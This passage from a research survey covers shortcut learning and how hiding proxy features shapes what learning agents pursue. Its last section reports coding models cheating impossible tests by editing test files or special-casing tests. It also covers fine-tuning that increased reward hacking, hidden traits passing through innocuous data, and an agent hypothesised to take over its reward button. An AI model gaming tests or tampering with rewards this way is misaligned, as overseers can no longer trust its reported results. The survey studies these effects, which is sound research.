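where both sums include only uncovered shortcuts. Aligned shortcuts point to the right label and misaligned ones to the wrong label. The classifier is right if the margin is positive.

For example, suppose the intended feature is right 95% of the time (salience 2.94), shortcut A 97% (3.48), shortcut B 90% (2.20) and shortcut C 80% (1.39). The table gives the margin for every combination of misaligned shortcuts.

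| Misaligned | Nothing covered | A covered | A and B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 6.53 | 4.33 |
| A | 3.05 | 6.53 | 4.33 |
| B | 5.61 | 2.13 | 4.33 |
| C | 7.23 | 3.76 | 1.56 |
| A and B | −1.34 | 2.13 | 4.33 |
| A and C | 0.28 | 3.76 | 1.56 |
| B and C | 2.84 | −0.64 | 1.56 |
| A, B and C | −4.12 | −0.64 | 1.56 |

When no shortcut is covered, the classifier is right even if B and C are misaligned, because A offsets them. Covering A lowers the margin in that case from 2.84 to −0.64, so the classifier gets it wrong. Covering B as well makes the classifier right in every case, because the intended feature easily outweighs C.

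Covering more shortcuts never lowers the worst-case margin. The margin is lowest when every uncovered shortcut is misaligned, and covering one removes a negative term from the sum. Here the lowest margin rises from −4.12 to −0.64 and then to 1.56. However, covering a shortcut can make the classifier wrong about a group of inputs it used to get right. This happens if the shortcut was aligned for that group and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's salience.

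A designer needs to cover only enough shortcuts for the intended feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined. Starting with the most salient keeps the number covered to a minimum. Covering B and C but not A would fail, because A alone (3.48) outweighs the intended feature (2.94).

Strictly speaking, nothing takes over from A in this example. The classifier's weights on B and C don't change when A is removed. It makes new mistakes because A no longer offsets the errors caused by B and C.

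The formula breaks down for features that are always right in training, as the coin and the end wall were in CoinRun, because their salience would be infinite. Alavi has a second version for this case. If a linear classifier trains for long enough on data it can separate perfectly, it approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A feature's salience is then the square of its magnitude, meaning how strongly it shows up in the input, and the same rule applies. Suppose the intended feature has magnitude 1 and three shortcuts have magnitudes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the two weaker shortcuts are misaligned, the margin is

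1 + 0.81 − 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.68

Covering the strongest shortcut reduces it to −0.13. In this version, the classifier's relative reliance on each remaining feature also grows by about 17%.

An agent could therefore rely more on a conspicuous wall than on a small coin, even though both predict reward perfectly. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes a similar problem in robots, which may learn an easy shortcut even when the intended feature better predicts the right action.

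The theory gives no way to identify the intended feature. Alavi proves that two situations can produce identical training data even though the intended feature in one is the shortcut in the other. On inputs where the two features disagree, any classifier's accuracies in the two situations add up to 100%, so no classifier can do well in both.

### Tests on deep networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, and the features in real pictures are not fully separate. One of Alavi's tests of the theory used photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto new backgrounds. A land or water background matched the bird 95% of the time, and the presence or absence of a watermark matched it 90%. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background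 was misleading.

As the theory predicts, accuracy improved in the worst case, pictures where both shortcuts were misleading. It rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

Another test used small pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut matched the animal 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy under training conditions and 0% on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts. Using the animals alone, a network could reach only about 73%, so the intended feature was less predictive than any single shortcut. Covering three of the shortcuts therefore helped little, raising worst-case accuracy to 22.1% at best. Covering all four raised it to 70.9%.

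Alavi examined 512 cases, each measuring how covering one more shortcut changed accuracy on a particular group of pictures. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. The one prediction that failed was that covering another shortcut would make no difference to groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already. Accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points on average. The table above assumes that the intended feature points to the right label, but these networks often couldn't identify the animal without the shortcuts.

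Accuracy fell most in a version with eight shortcuts. After covering four, Alavi tested the network on pictures in which only some or all of the other four were misleading. The network had learned to ignore the four covered shortcuts, but not shortcuts in general. Its average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, with significant drops in 11 of the 15 groups and no increases.

Deep networks can also start using a feature they had neglected. In one run with four shortcuts, the ordinary network made almost no use of the faint stripes, and randomising them moved its cat-versus-dog score by only 0.08. Once the other three shortcuts were covered, randomising the stripes moved the score by 2.97. In this run a new proxy did take over, which the linear theory doesn't explain. Gradient starvation might explain it, since a network that can already classify the images using easy features gets little training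 signal about other features.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Alavi also proposes a procedure, PEEL, for finding out which shortcuts a model uses:

1. Propose edits that should not change the right answer, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Measure how far each edit moves the model's score, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the picture.
3. Inspect a sample of the edits that move the score, and discard any type that too often damages the intended feature.
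4. Retrain the model on pictures edited at random in the remaining ways. Repeat until no edit moves the score more than the harmless ones do.

In the linear theory, ranking edits by their effect finds the shortcuts in order of salience. The search needs to measure changes in the score, not just in the answer. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A search for changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight every time and raised worst-case accuracy to 71.2%. Similarly, a designer who hides one feature at a time from a trained agent and watches whether it acts differently could miss every proxy it uses.

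A second version of the procedure, MD-PEEL, uses the classifier's mistakes to propose edits. Other AI models describe the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, compare them with pictures it gets confidently right, and use the differences to guess which shortcuts it relies on. On the bird photographs, one run found the watermark only in the second round, after the background was covered.

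MD-PEEL was much better at identifying shortcuts than at removing them. Worst-case accuracy on the bird photographs reached 98.0% when exact tools edited the background and watermark, but 78.9% when an image generator made the edits. Across three sets of pictures, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background. On celebrity photographs, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, worst-case accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training (42.8% against 44.8%). The procedure also failed on a language task in which a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. It found differences in writing style but confirmed neither of the shortcuts Alavi expected, overlapping words and negation.

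Edits that damage the intended feature can do more harm than edits that do nothing. Suppose a fraction δ of the edited inputs have their intended feature reversed but keep their old label. The feature's reliability in training then falls from p to

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

In the worked example with A and B covered, this must stay above 80%, the reliability of C, so the designer can tolerate damage to just under 17% of the inputs. In the bird photographs, however, damaging only 5% of the edited pictures reduced worst-case accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered.

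Alavi traces this fragility partly to the shortage of waterbirds, which made up 21% of the pictures. When one label is more common, the classifier learns a constant preference for it. If the common label has probability q, this preference equals log(q / (1 − q)), and it reduces the margin on inputs with the rarer label by the same amount.

### From a classifier's answers to an agent's goals

PEEL randomises shortcuts rather than deleting them. The linear rule should work much the same way while a shortcut is hidden, provided the remaining features don't reveal it. But the rule can't predict how a model will respond once the shortcut is visible again, because the model hasn't been trained on it.

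Applying the rule to an agent's goals would require further assumptions. At a fork in a maze, for instance, the agent would have to add up the evidence for each route and take the one with the larger total. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied is compatible with that assumption, since a few distances helped predict whether it went to the cheese or the corner. Features may not simply add up in other networks. *MiMu* (2025), which tackles several shortcuts at once, suggests that a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves open how the two interact.

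The features would also have to vary independently once the right action is known, but in CoinRun the coin and the wall always appeared together. Suau and colleagues' agents created new correlations through their own behaviour. Unlike a classifier, whose training pictures stay the same whatever it answers, an agent can go to different places when a proxy is hidden, which changes the experience from which it learns about everything else.

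A habit such as going right would probably enter the sum as a constant, like the preference for a common label. If moving right is the best action 95% of the time, the constant is 2.94, which exactly cancels an intended feature that is correct 95% of the time. Hiding every visible shortcut would not remove it. This is only an analogy, but it fits the earlier prediction that a CoinRun agent trained with the wall hidden would still run past a misplaced coin.

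Finally, the rule predicts single answers, but a goal shows up over many actions. An agent that chooses the wrong direction at one fork may correct itself at the next, or may end up somewhere it never went during training. A positive margin at each familiar step would therefore not be enough to determine which goal the agent pursues.

Robots provide some evidence about substitution in systems that act, although these robots learned from demonstrations instead of reward. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026) trained robot-control models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle. Either the written instruction (the intended feature) or the camera angle (a proxy) was enough to identify the task. The experimenters then paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle.

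Among models trained on the same demonstrations, some often did the task that matched the camera angle, but a small model called SmolVLA never did. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language generally made it perform worse, and one replacement made it especially prone to follow the camera. So a cue's reliability in the training data does not determine how salient it will be. In traces of the models' internal activity, the camera angle influenced the early layers of every model examined, but SmolVLA used the instruction to correct for it in later layers, which may explain why it did not follow the camera.

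Gerigk and colleagues then trained models against an adversary that tried to identify the task from their representation of the image. The camera angle was still visible in the picture, but the model's representation of it kept changing, which made the instruction a more consistent guide. The models relied more on the instruction, and the shortcut often disappeared altogether. The intended feature took over here, but there were few alternatives, since the experiment was designed as a choice between the instruction and a single visual cue.

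Simply removing a proxy feature has also worked for robots. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), robots that received readings of their own body position relied on them too heavily and reproduced the movements from their training. Robots trained without the readings succeeded 85% of the time at new heights, compared with 0% for robots trained with them, and 64% of the time at new horizontal positions, compared with 6%. Two wide-angle cameras on their wrists showed them everything relevant to the task. With a poorer view, they might not have had an adequate substitute for the readings.

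A more direct test would give a reinforcement-learning agent the intended feature and two proxies, each of which sometimes fails in training. The experimenter could randomise one proxy and see what the agent does when the other is misleading. *Spurious Tool Use* compares an agent's results on the worst combination of task and cue with its average, and the same measure would suit this test. If Alavi's rule carries over, the agent may get worse when only the remaining proxy is misleading, but should do at least as well as before when both are. Repeating the test with the proxy hidden instead of randomised would show whether hiding has the same effect.

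## What happens when the hidden feature becomes visible

A designer who paints over the end wall in CoinRun during training probably won't be there to paint over it later. The agent's behavior will then depend on whether the wall becomes visible again and, if it does, whether the agent is still learning.

### The feature stays hidden

A feature can stay hidden permanently, as in Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agent, whose input never includes the opponent, in training or afterwards. This works only while the mask keeps the feature out of the input. Deleting an entry from a list is reliable, but covering an object in a camera image requires software that finds the object first. If the software misses it, the agent sees an object it never saw in training.

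### The feature appears after learning has stopped

Many agents stop learning before deployment. Such an agent can't acquire a new goal when the wall appears, but it may still react to the wall. Its reaction depends partly on whether the designer deleted or randomised the wall during training, and a single-layer network is enough to show why.

Suppose the network predicts reward from two inputs, c for the coin and z for the wall, by computing w_c × c + w_z × z. After each example, gradient descent changes the wall's weight by

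Δw_z = η × (reward − prediction) × z

where η is the learning rate. If the designer deletes the wall by holding z at 0, the change is always 0, however wrong the prediction was. The weight keeps whatever random value it had before training. When the wall finally appears, the network adds that arbitrary value to its prediction.

Now suppose the designer randomises the wall instead, so that z is 1 or −1 regardless of the reward. The wall's contribution is then pure noise, which adds w_z² to the average squared error. Training can remove that error only by bringing w_z to 0. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out how fast this happens. For an irrelevant input that is uncorrelated with the others, and with no noise in the rewards,

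w_z(t) = w_z(0) × e^(−vt/τ)

where v measures how much the input varies and τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. With v = 1, a weight that starts at 0.2 falls to 0.01 by the time t = 3τ. With v = 0, it stays at 0.2 forever. Advani and Saxe call the directions in which nothing is learned a "frozen subspace".

One small leftover weight has little effect, but a picture has thousands of inputs. If 1,000 hidden pixels have random leftover weights of about 0.03 each and all light up together, their sum will typically be about 0.95, positive or negative, which could nearly double or nearly cancel a prediction of 1. Designers can reduce the problem by starting with very small weights or by using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In deep linear networks, plain gradient descent leaves frozen weights in place, and they harm performance on new inputs. *Minnorm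 training* (2018) describes another method that shrinks them.

Randomising has a similar effect to weight decay in at least one richer model. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) analysed networks with a fixed random layer in front of the trained one and found that adding enough random noise to the training inputs amounts to a penalty on large weights.

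Holding a feature at a constant other than 0 has a different effect. If z is always 1, its weight receives the same updates as the network's bias, the constant the network adds to every prediction. If both start at 0 and the right prediction is always 1, each ends up at 0.5, and the prediction drops to 0 if z later changes to −1. So painting the wall sky blue may not be equivalent to deleting it, even though the wall looks just as hidden to a person.

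Deeper networks may be more likely to ignore an input that stayed constant in training. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on logical functions whose inputs are all 1 or −1, leaving some combinations of inputs out of training. In one example the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, and x₁ is always 1 in training. Infinitely many functions fit that data, because any added term multiplied by (1 − x₁) is zero when x₁ is 1. Abbe and colleagues proved that several simple kinds of network favour the function with the least weight on products of many inputs, which here is x₂ + x₃x₄ and ignores x₁. In experiments, they found the same tendency in some Transformers, the architecture behind language models, although very large learning rates and some other architectures weakened it.

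That function ignores x₁. This is wrong in this example, because the target depends on x₁, but it is what a designer would want if x₁ were a proxy. The training data would be the same in both cases, so hiding x₁ works in the proxy case only because the network's built-in bias happens to favor the function the designer wants.

The one-layer analysis applies less well to agents that learn from images. In a convolutional network, the filters that process the wall were trained on the rest of the image. The agent may therefore treat the wall like something familiar, much as agents trained on yellow lines sometimes chose green ones that looked the same in a single colour channel.

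Unfamiliar scenery often just makes agents perform worse. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) describes agents that learned to control simulated bodies in front of a fixed background and were then tested with moving video behind them. With the more distracting videos, all but one of the existing methods performed poorly, though the paper's own method did better. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) measures such drops in performance one feature at a time, for example by training agents without distractors and then adding figures that look like the agent. Both tests measure how much performance drops, not whether the agents have adopted proxy goals.

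*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated robot arms trained with and without random changes to the scene's appearance. The arms trained with random changes coped better with unfamiliar visual changes. But their networks' weights were larger overall, so the one-layer result describes what should happen to an irrelevant input, not to a whole network. Under some training conditions, these arms even failed when the simulator returned to its plain default appearance, which the random changes had not prepared them for.

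### The feature appears while the agent is still learning

If training continues after the wall comes back, reward could start to strengthen responses to it. Psychologists have studied a similar question in animals.

Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue reliably predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned little about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. This effect is called *blocking*. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that it ruled out the idea that animals learn simply because a cue and an outcome occur close together. The outcome also has to be unexpected.

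The Rescorla–Wagner model, from 1972, turns this into a rule. *How common is a common error term?* gives it as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. The learning rate α depends on the cue, and the learning rate β depends on the outcome. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. All cues on a trial share the error λ − ΣV, so once one cue fully predicts the outcome, there is no error left for learning about another.

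In an example with λ = 1, α and β combine into a single learning rate of 0.1 for the intended feature and 0.3 for the proxy. If both features are visible from the start, the proxy gains three times as much value as the intended feature on every trial. The values stop changing when they add up to 1, with 0.25 for the intended feature and 0.75 for the proxy.

If the agent first learns from the intended feature alone, that feature's value rises to 1. Revealing the proxy then has no effect, because the error is already 0. If the proxy is revealed when the intended feature's value is only 0.8, the two features split the remaining 0.2 in the same one-to-three ratio.

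| When the proxy becomes visible | Final value of intended feature | Final value of proxy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| When the intended feature has reached 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| When the intended feature has reached 1 | 1 | 0 |

The intended feature ends up with the higher value if its value passes one third before the proxy appears, which takes only four trials at these learning rates. So a short period of hiding could determine which feature the agent would follow if the two later conflicted.

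In policy-gradient training, the advantage is a similar error term. If the critic already predicts the reward from the coin, seeing a wall next to the coin doesn't improve the prediction, and the average advantage stays near 0. Training then does little to strengthen a response to the wall.

Changing the size or kind of reward disrupts blocking and restores learning about the second cue. Timing can matter too, because reinforcement-learning algorithms predict reward from one moment to the next, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment. If a signpost comes into view well before the coin, the critic can use it to predict reward earlier, so the signpost may gain value even if the agent has learned everything about coins.

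Animals also learn more slowly about a cue they have often met without reward, which the rule does not explain. A hidden feature gets no such exposure. The effect itself is less dependable than textbook accounts suggest, since *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers have had trouble reproducing it in rats.

### Hiding and revealing part of a picture

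The closest experiments to hiding a feature and then revealing it use image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) cut small photographs in half and fed each half into a separate branch of a network. They blurred the right half during the first part of training, then restored it and trained for another 180 passes through the data. Without any blur, units in the final layer responded to both halves about equally, but if the blur had lasted long enough, they responded only to the left half.

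These networks lost some accuracy by not using the right half, which contained useful information. A network would gain even less accuracy by starting to use a proxy that merely duplicates the intended feature.

The same researchers reproduced the effect in much simpler networks in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023). Each network added together the outputs of two parallel chains of linear layers. When they shut one chain for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned everything, and reopening the first made no difference. Shutting a chain late in training, between passes 750 and 900, had almost no effect. Shutting one between those two periods affected only what the network had not yet learned.

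The effect was stronger in deeper networks. The update to each weight in a chain is multiplied by the other weights in that chain, so a chain that gets a head start also learns faster.

In one variation, the experimenters permanently removed a feature from the open chain while the other chain was shut. When they reopened the second chain, it learned only that feature. By analogy, an agent that first sees a proxy late in training would use it only to predict the part of the reward that the intended feature didn't already predict. That part would be large if the intended feature were often off screen or too small to make out.

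In the 2022 experiments, early hiding sometimes had no lasting effect. In a one-layer network with uncorrelated inputs, removing one input did not change what the network learned about the others. That exception shouldn't apply to a proxy, which is by definition correlated with the intended feature. In a deep linear network with a single chain, the effect wore off because training eventually reached the one best solution. With two chains, any division of the computation between them gives the same output, so nothing pushes the network to change its early solution. An agent is in much the same position when a coin and a wall always appear together.

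Networks trained instead to fill in missing patches of one video frame using another were much less sensitive to early disruption. Some agents also learn to predict or reconstruct what they observe, which might lead them to represent a revealed wall in detail. Representing the wall would make it easier to pursue, but only reward could make the agent pursue it.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

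The best evidence from reinforcement learning comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which Jason Brown and Edward Young published in May 2026. They trained agents in random 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Every agent trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million.

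With three colours and four shapes, this gave 108 agents. Brown and Young later added agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some test objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects much as chess players are rated. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

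Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects.

Agents tended to keep what they learned first. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, long after it had stopped getting rewards for either.

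Existing values also inhibited new ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. This closely resembles blocking, because red already predicted reward and so the agent learned little about the cross, even though crosses were normally the feature agents learned most readily.

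### Predicting what an agent will value

Brown and Young also developed a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. S is a table that sets how strongly each feature affects learning, and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training then adjusts w to increase

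P + τh(P)

Here h(P) is the entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to go to the object or not. The number τ sets how much the simulation favours such randomness, which keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. With no other object in the maze, training that runs to completion stops when v = 1/τ, and the new numbers are

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

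The term 1/τ − v_old plays the same role as λ − ΣV in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a resemblance Brown and Young point out. This term is the difference between the value that training requires and the value the object already has, and this difference is divided among the object's features according to their strength.

A simplified calculation shows how blocking arises. It uses the fitted strengths (4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds) and the fitted 1/τ of 1.43, leaves out spillover, and starts every value at 0. Training on a red cross alone gives crosses a value of 0.95. Training on a red diamond first gives red a value of 0.81, which leaves a gap of only 0.63 when training on the red cross begins. Crosses then end up with a value of 0.42, less than half of the 0.95 they get from training on the red cross alone.

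The method has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Its average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. It correctly predicted the object the agent preferred 87.7% of the time. No method that adds up the values of features could have had an error below 0.125.

However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. The gap was wider when the researchers fitted each version to agents trained on one object and used it to predict agents trained on two (0.185 against 0.202). Order therefore explains only a small part of the differences between agents. This is a reason for caution about hiding, which depends entirely on order, but the average includes many agents whose two objects had nothing in common. Brown and Young saw strong effects of order only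 when the objects shared a feature, and the objects used before and after a proxy appears would share the intended feature.

In the model's fitted table, training on diamonds raises the value of circles about a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds, even though no agent had trained to reach a circle. An agent that has stopped learning can therefore be somewhat drawn to a feature the first time it appears, just because the feature resembles something the agent already pursues.

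### An experiment that would test hiding directly

Brown and Young did not directly test hiding and then revealing a proxy. Their second stage changed the goal, whereas revealing a proxy leaves the goal unchanged and adds a feature that correlates with it. They also removed the diamond when they introduced the cross, and they used only one random seed for each agent.

Their mazes would suit a direct test. In the first stage, the agent would earn reward for reaching a ring, the intended feature. In the second, a cross would always appear in the same square as the ring, with the reward unchanged. The experimenters would then put the ring and the cross in different places and see where the agent went. Using the cross as the proxy would make the test demanding, since agents learn about crosses so readily.

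The comparison would need agents that saw both markers from the start, and agents that stopped learning just before the cross appeared. Another group would see the cross at random places during the first stage, to compare hiding with randomising. Varying the length of the first stage would test the worked example's prediction that the better agents already know the ring, the less the cross should attract them. The experimenters should also keep training some agents long after the reveal, in case the advantage wears off as it did in the single-chain networks.

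### When the new feature offers an easier reward

Blocking protects the intended goal only while the newly visible feature brings no extra reward. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case where the feature does bring extra reward. The designers want an agent to put an apricot on a plate, and a person watching through a camera presses a reward button when they see one. At first the agent can earn reward only by providing a real apricot. Later it becomes able to make fake apricots with little effort, or to take control of the button.

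Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem, which he marks as untested. Several variables describe the environment, and one of them, E₁, stands for a real apricot on the plate. In the first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by limiting every output to between 0 and 0.5. This keeps some of the other variables at 0, and the reward exactly equals E₁. When the designers lift the restriction, some of those variables can change, and certain values produce reward without an apricot, more easily than before. Yudkowsky expects current training methods to teach the agent to produce apricots in the first phase and to use the easier ways of getting reward afterwards.

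The Rescorla–Wagner rule and the advantage formula both imply that learning about real apricots first won't prevent an agent from later learning to pursue fakes, if fakes earn more reward than its experience predicts. Suppose a real apricot takes ten steps to reach and a fake takes two, and each earns 1 point. The critic has learned to expect about 0.1 points per step. The first time the agent tries a fake, it earns 0.5 points per step, so the advantage is positive and training strengthens whatever led to the fake. Learning about real apricots first may delay this change, since an agent that reliably fetches them will rarely try anything else.

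This is reward misspecification by Langosco and colleagues' definitions, because the second phase no longer rewards only the intended goal. But a milder version can occur even with a correct reward. If a wall is visible from much further away than the coin beside it, an agent that heads for the wall will find the coin sooner. In mazes where the agent loses points for every step, this earns a higher score, so training will reinforce heading for the wall. The agent can then adopt the proxy goal for the same reason it would have if the wall had been visible from the start.

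Yudkowsky considers two remedies. One is a training method that makes the agent pursue the cause of its observations, the apricot itself, instead of the observations. The other is to expand the agent's abilities in stages, each of which opens a new way to get reward without an apricot. In the early stages, an extra signal marks when the agent has earned reward this way. The designers later switch the signal off and see whether the agent still avoids new ways to get reward without an apricot. Yudkowsky thinks this would be easier to try, but worries that the agent might learn only to avoid tampering with the reward, and would stop pursuing apricots if somebody else interfered with the button.

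Stopping all learning before the easier methods become available would also keep the agent from being trained to use them. Yudkowsky rules this out because he wants an agent that uses its new abilities to get better at providing apricots.

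## Hiding information from language models

A coding assistant can cheat much as Yudkowsky's agent could fake an apricot. Its developers want working software and check for it with automatic tests, but the assistant may find a way to pass the tests with software that doesn't work. Such assistants are *language models*, networks that learn to predict text in small pieces called *tokens*.

Hiding works differently on language models because they learn in stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a large collection of text, mostly written by people. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples, or with rewards, to turn it into a useful assistant. The CoinRun agent started with random weights and had never encountered a wall, whereas a language model already has representations of tests, cheating, flattery and most other things that could become a proxy when fine-tuning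 begins. Hiding a feature during fine-tuning therefore withholds a cue without removing the concept from the model. To withhold the concept as well, developers would have to remove it from the pretraining text or block the model's internal representation of it.

### Hiding the tests from a coding agent

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from two established collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They either altered one expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3, or added a second test that contradicted the first. The prompt told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated.

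OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one altered answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the test files. Others wrote code that checked for a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that gave a different answer the second time it ran.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop a model from tailoring its code to tests it had read. Most of the few attempts that passed with the tests hidden seem to have used code flexible enough to handle unexpected tests.

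Hiding the tests removed an opportunity to cheat, but it can't have changed what the models pursue, because the experiment involved no training. A model that behaved well only because it couldn't see the tests would go back to cheating if it could see them again.

Hiding tests throughout training might shape a model's goals. A model can hardly earn reward by tailoring its code to tests it can't see, so training would not strengthen that habit. But training also would not teach the model not to exploit visible tests, and the model already knows from pretraining what tests are. Researchers could check what such a model had learned by training it with hidden tests and then giving it impossible tasks with visible ones.

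Stricter prompts and the option to hand a task to a person also reduced cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The wording made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks. On SWE-bench, letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task to a person cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, although the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

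### Hiding the instruction behind a behaviour

Hiding information during fine-tuning can also make a model's behaviour worse. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied *reward hacking*, which here means exploiting how a task is marked instead of doing it properly. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included an incorrect test. They used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to tell the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. It did so 28% of the time.

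The researchers used an AI judge and their own inspection to discard all of these answers, and kept 146 honest ones. They then trained the model on the honest answers without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, the model hacked less often.

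The likely cause is the *reasoning traces*, the text that the model wrote before each final answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Without the instruction to explain this reasoning, the model can learn to reproduce it only by becoming more inclined to think about passing tests, which can lead to hacks on new problems.

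Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Training without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. Every model hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in. They did not try training on the final answers alone, which would have shown how much the traces mattered. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

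Alex Turner, a co-author of shard theory, suggested the idea behind the experiment. He sees the result as evidence that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which is the first step in the argument for hiding proxy features. A commenter on the post argues that the experiment supports only the narrower claim that training on written reasoning makes a model write more reasoning of that kind. The training may not strengthen the internal computation that originally produced the text, because gradient updates make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same text.

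### Traits that survive filtering

A careful reader could find the suspicious reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' data. Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, an effect called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on these lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat.

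A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how strongly each output on the number task responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, its parameters change by

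Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

This is never negative, so the step moves the student partly towards the teacher or perpendicular to that direction, whatever the outputs are about. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that traits pass most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model, though they can pass between different models if the training queries cover a wide range of topics. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly explains that the number lists mean nothing by themselves but carry information about the teacher to a student with the same arbitrary internal connections. The transfer can be imprecise.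 *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express either the teacher's trait or a related one.

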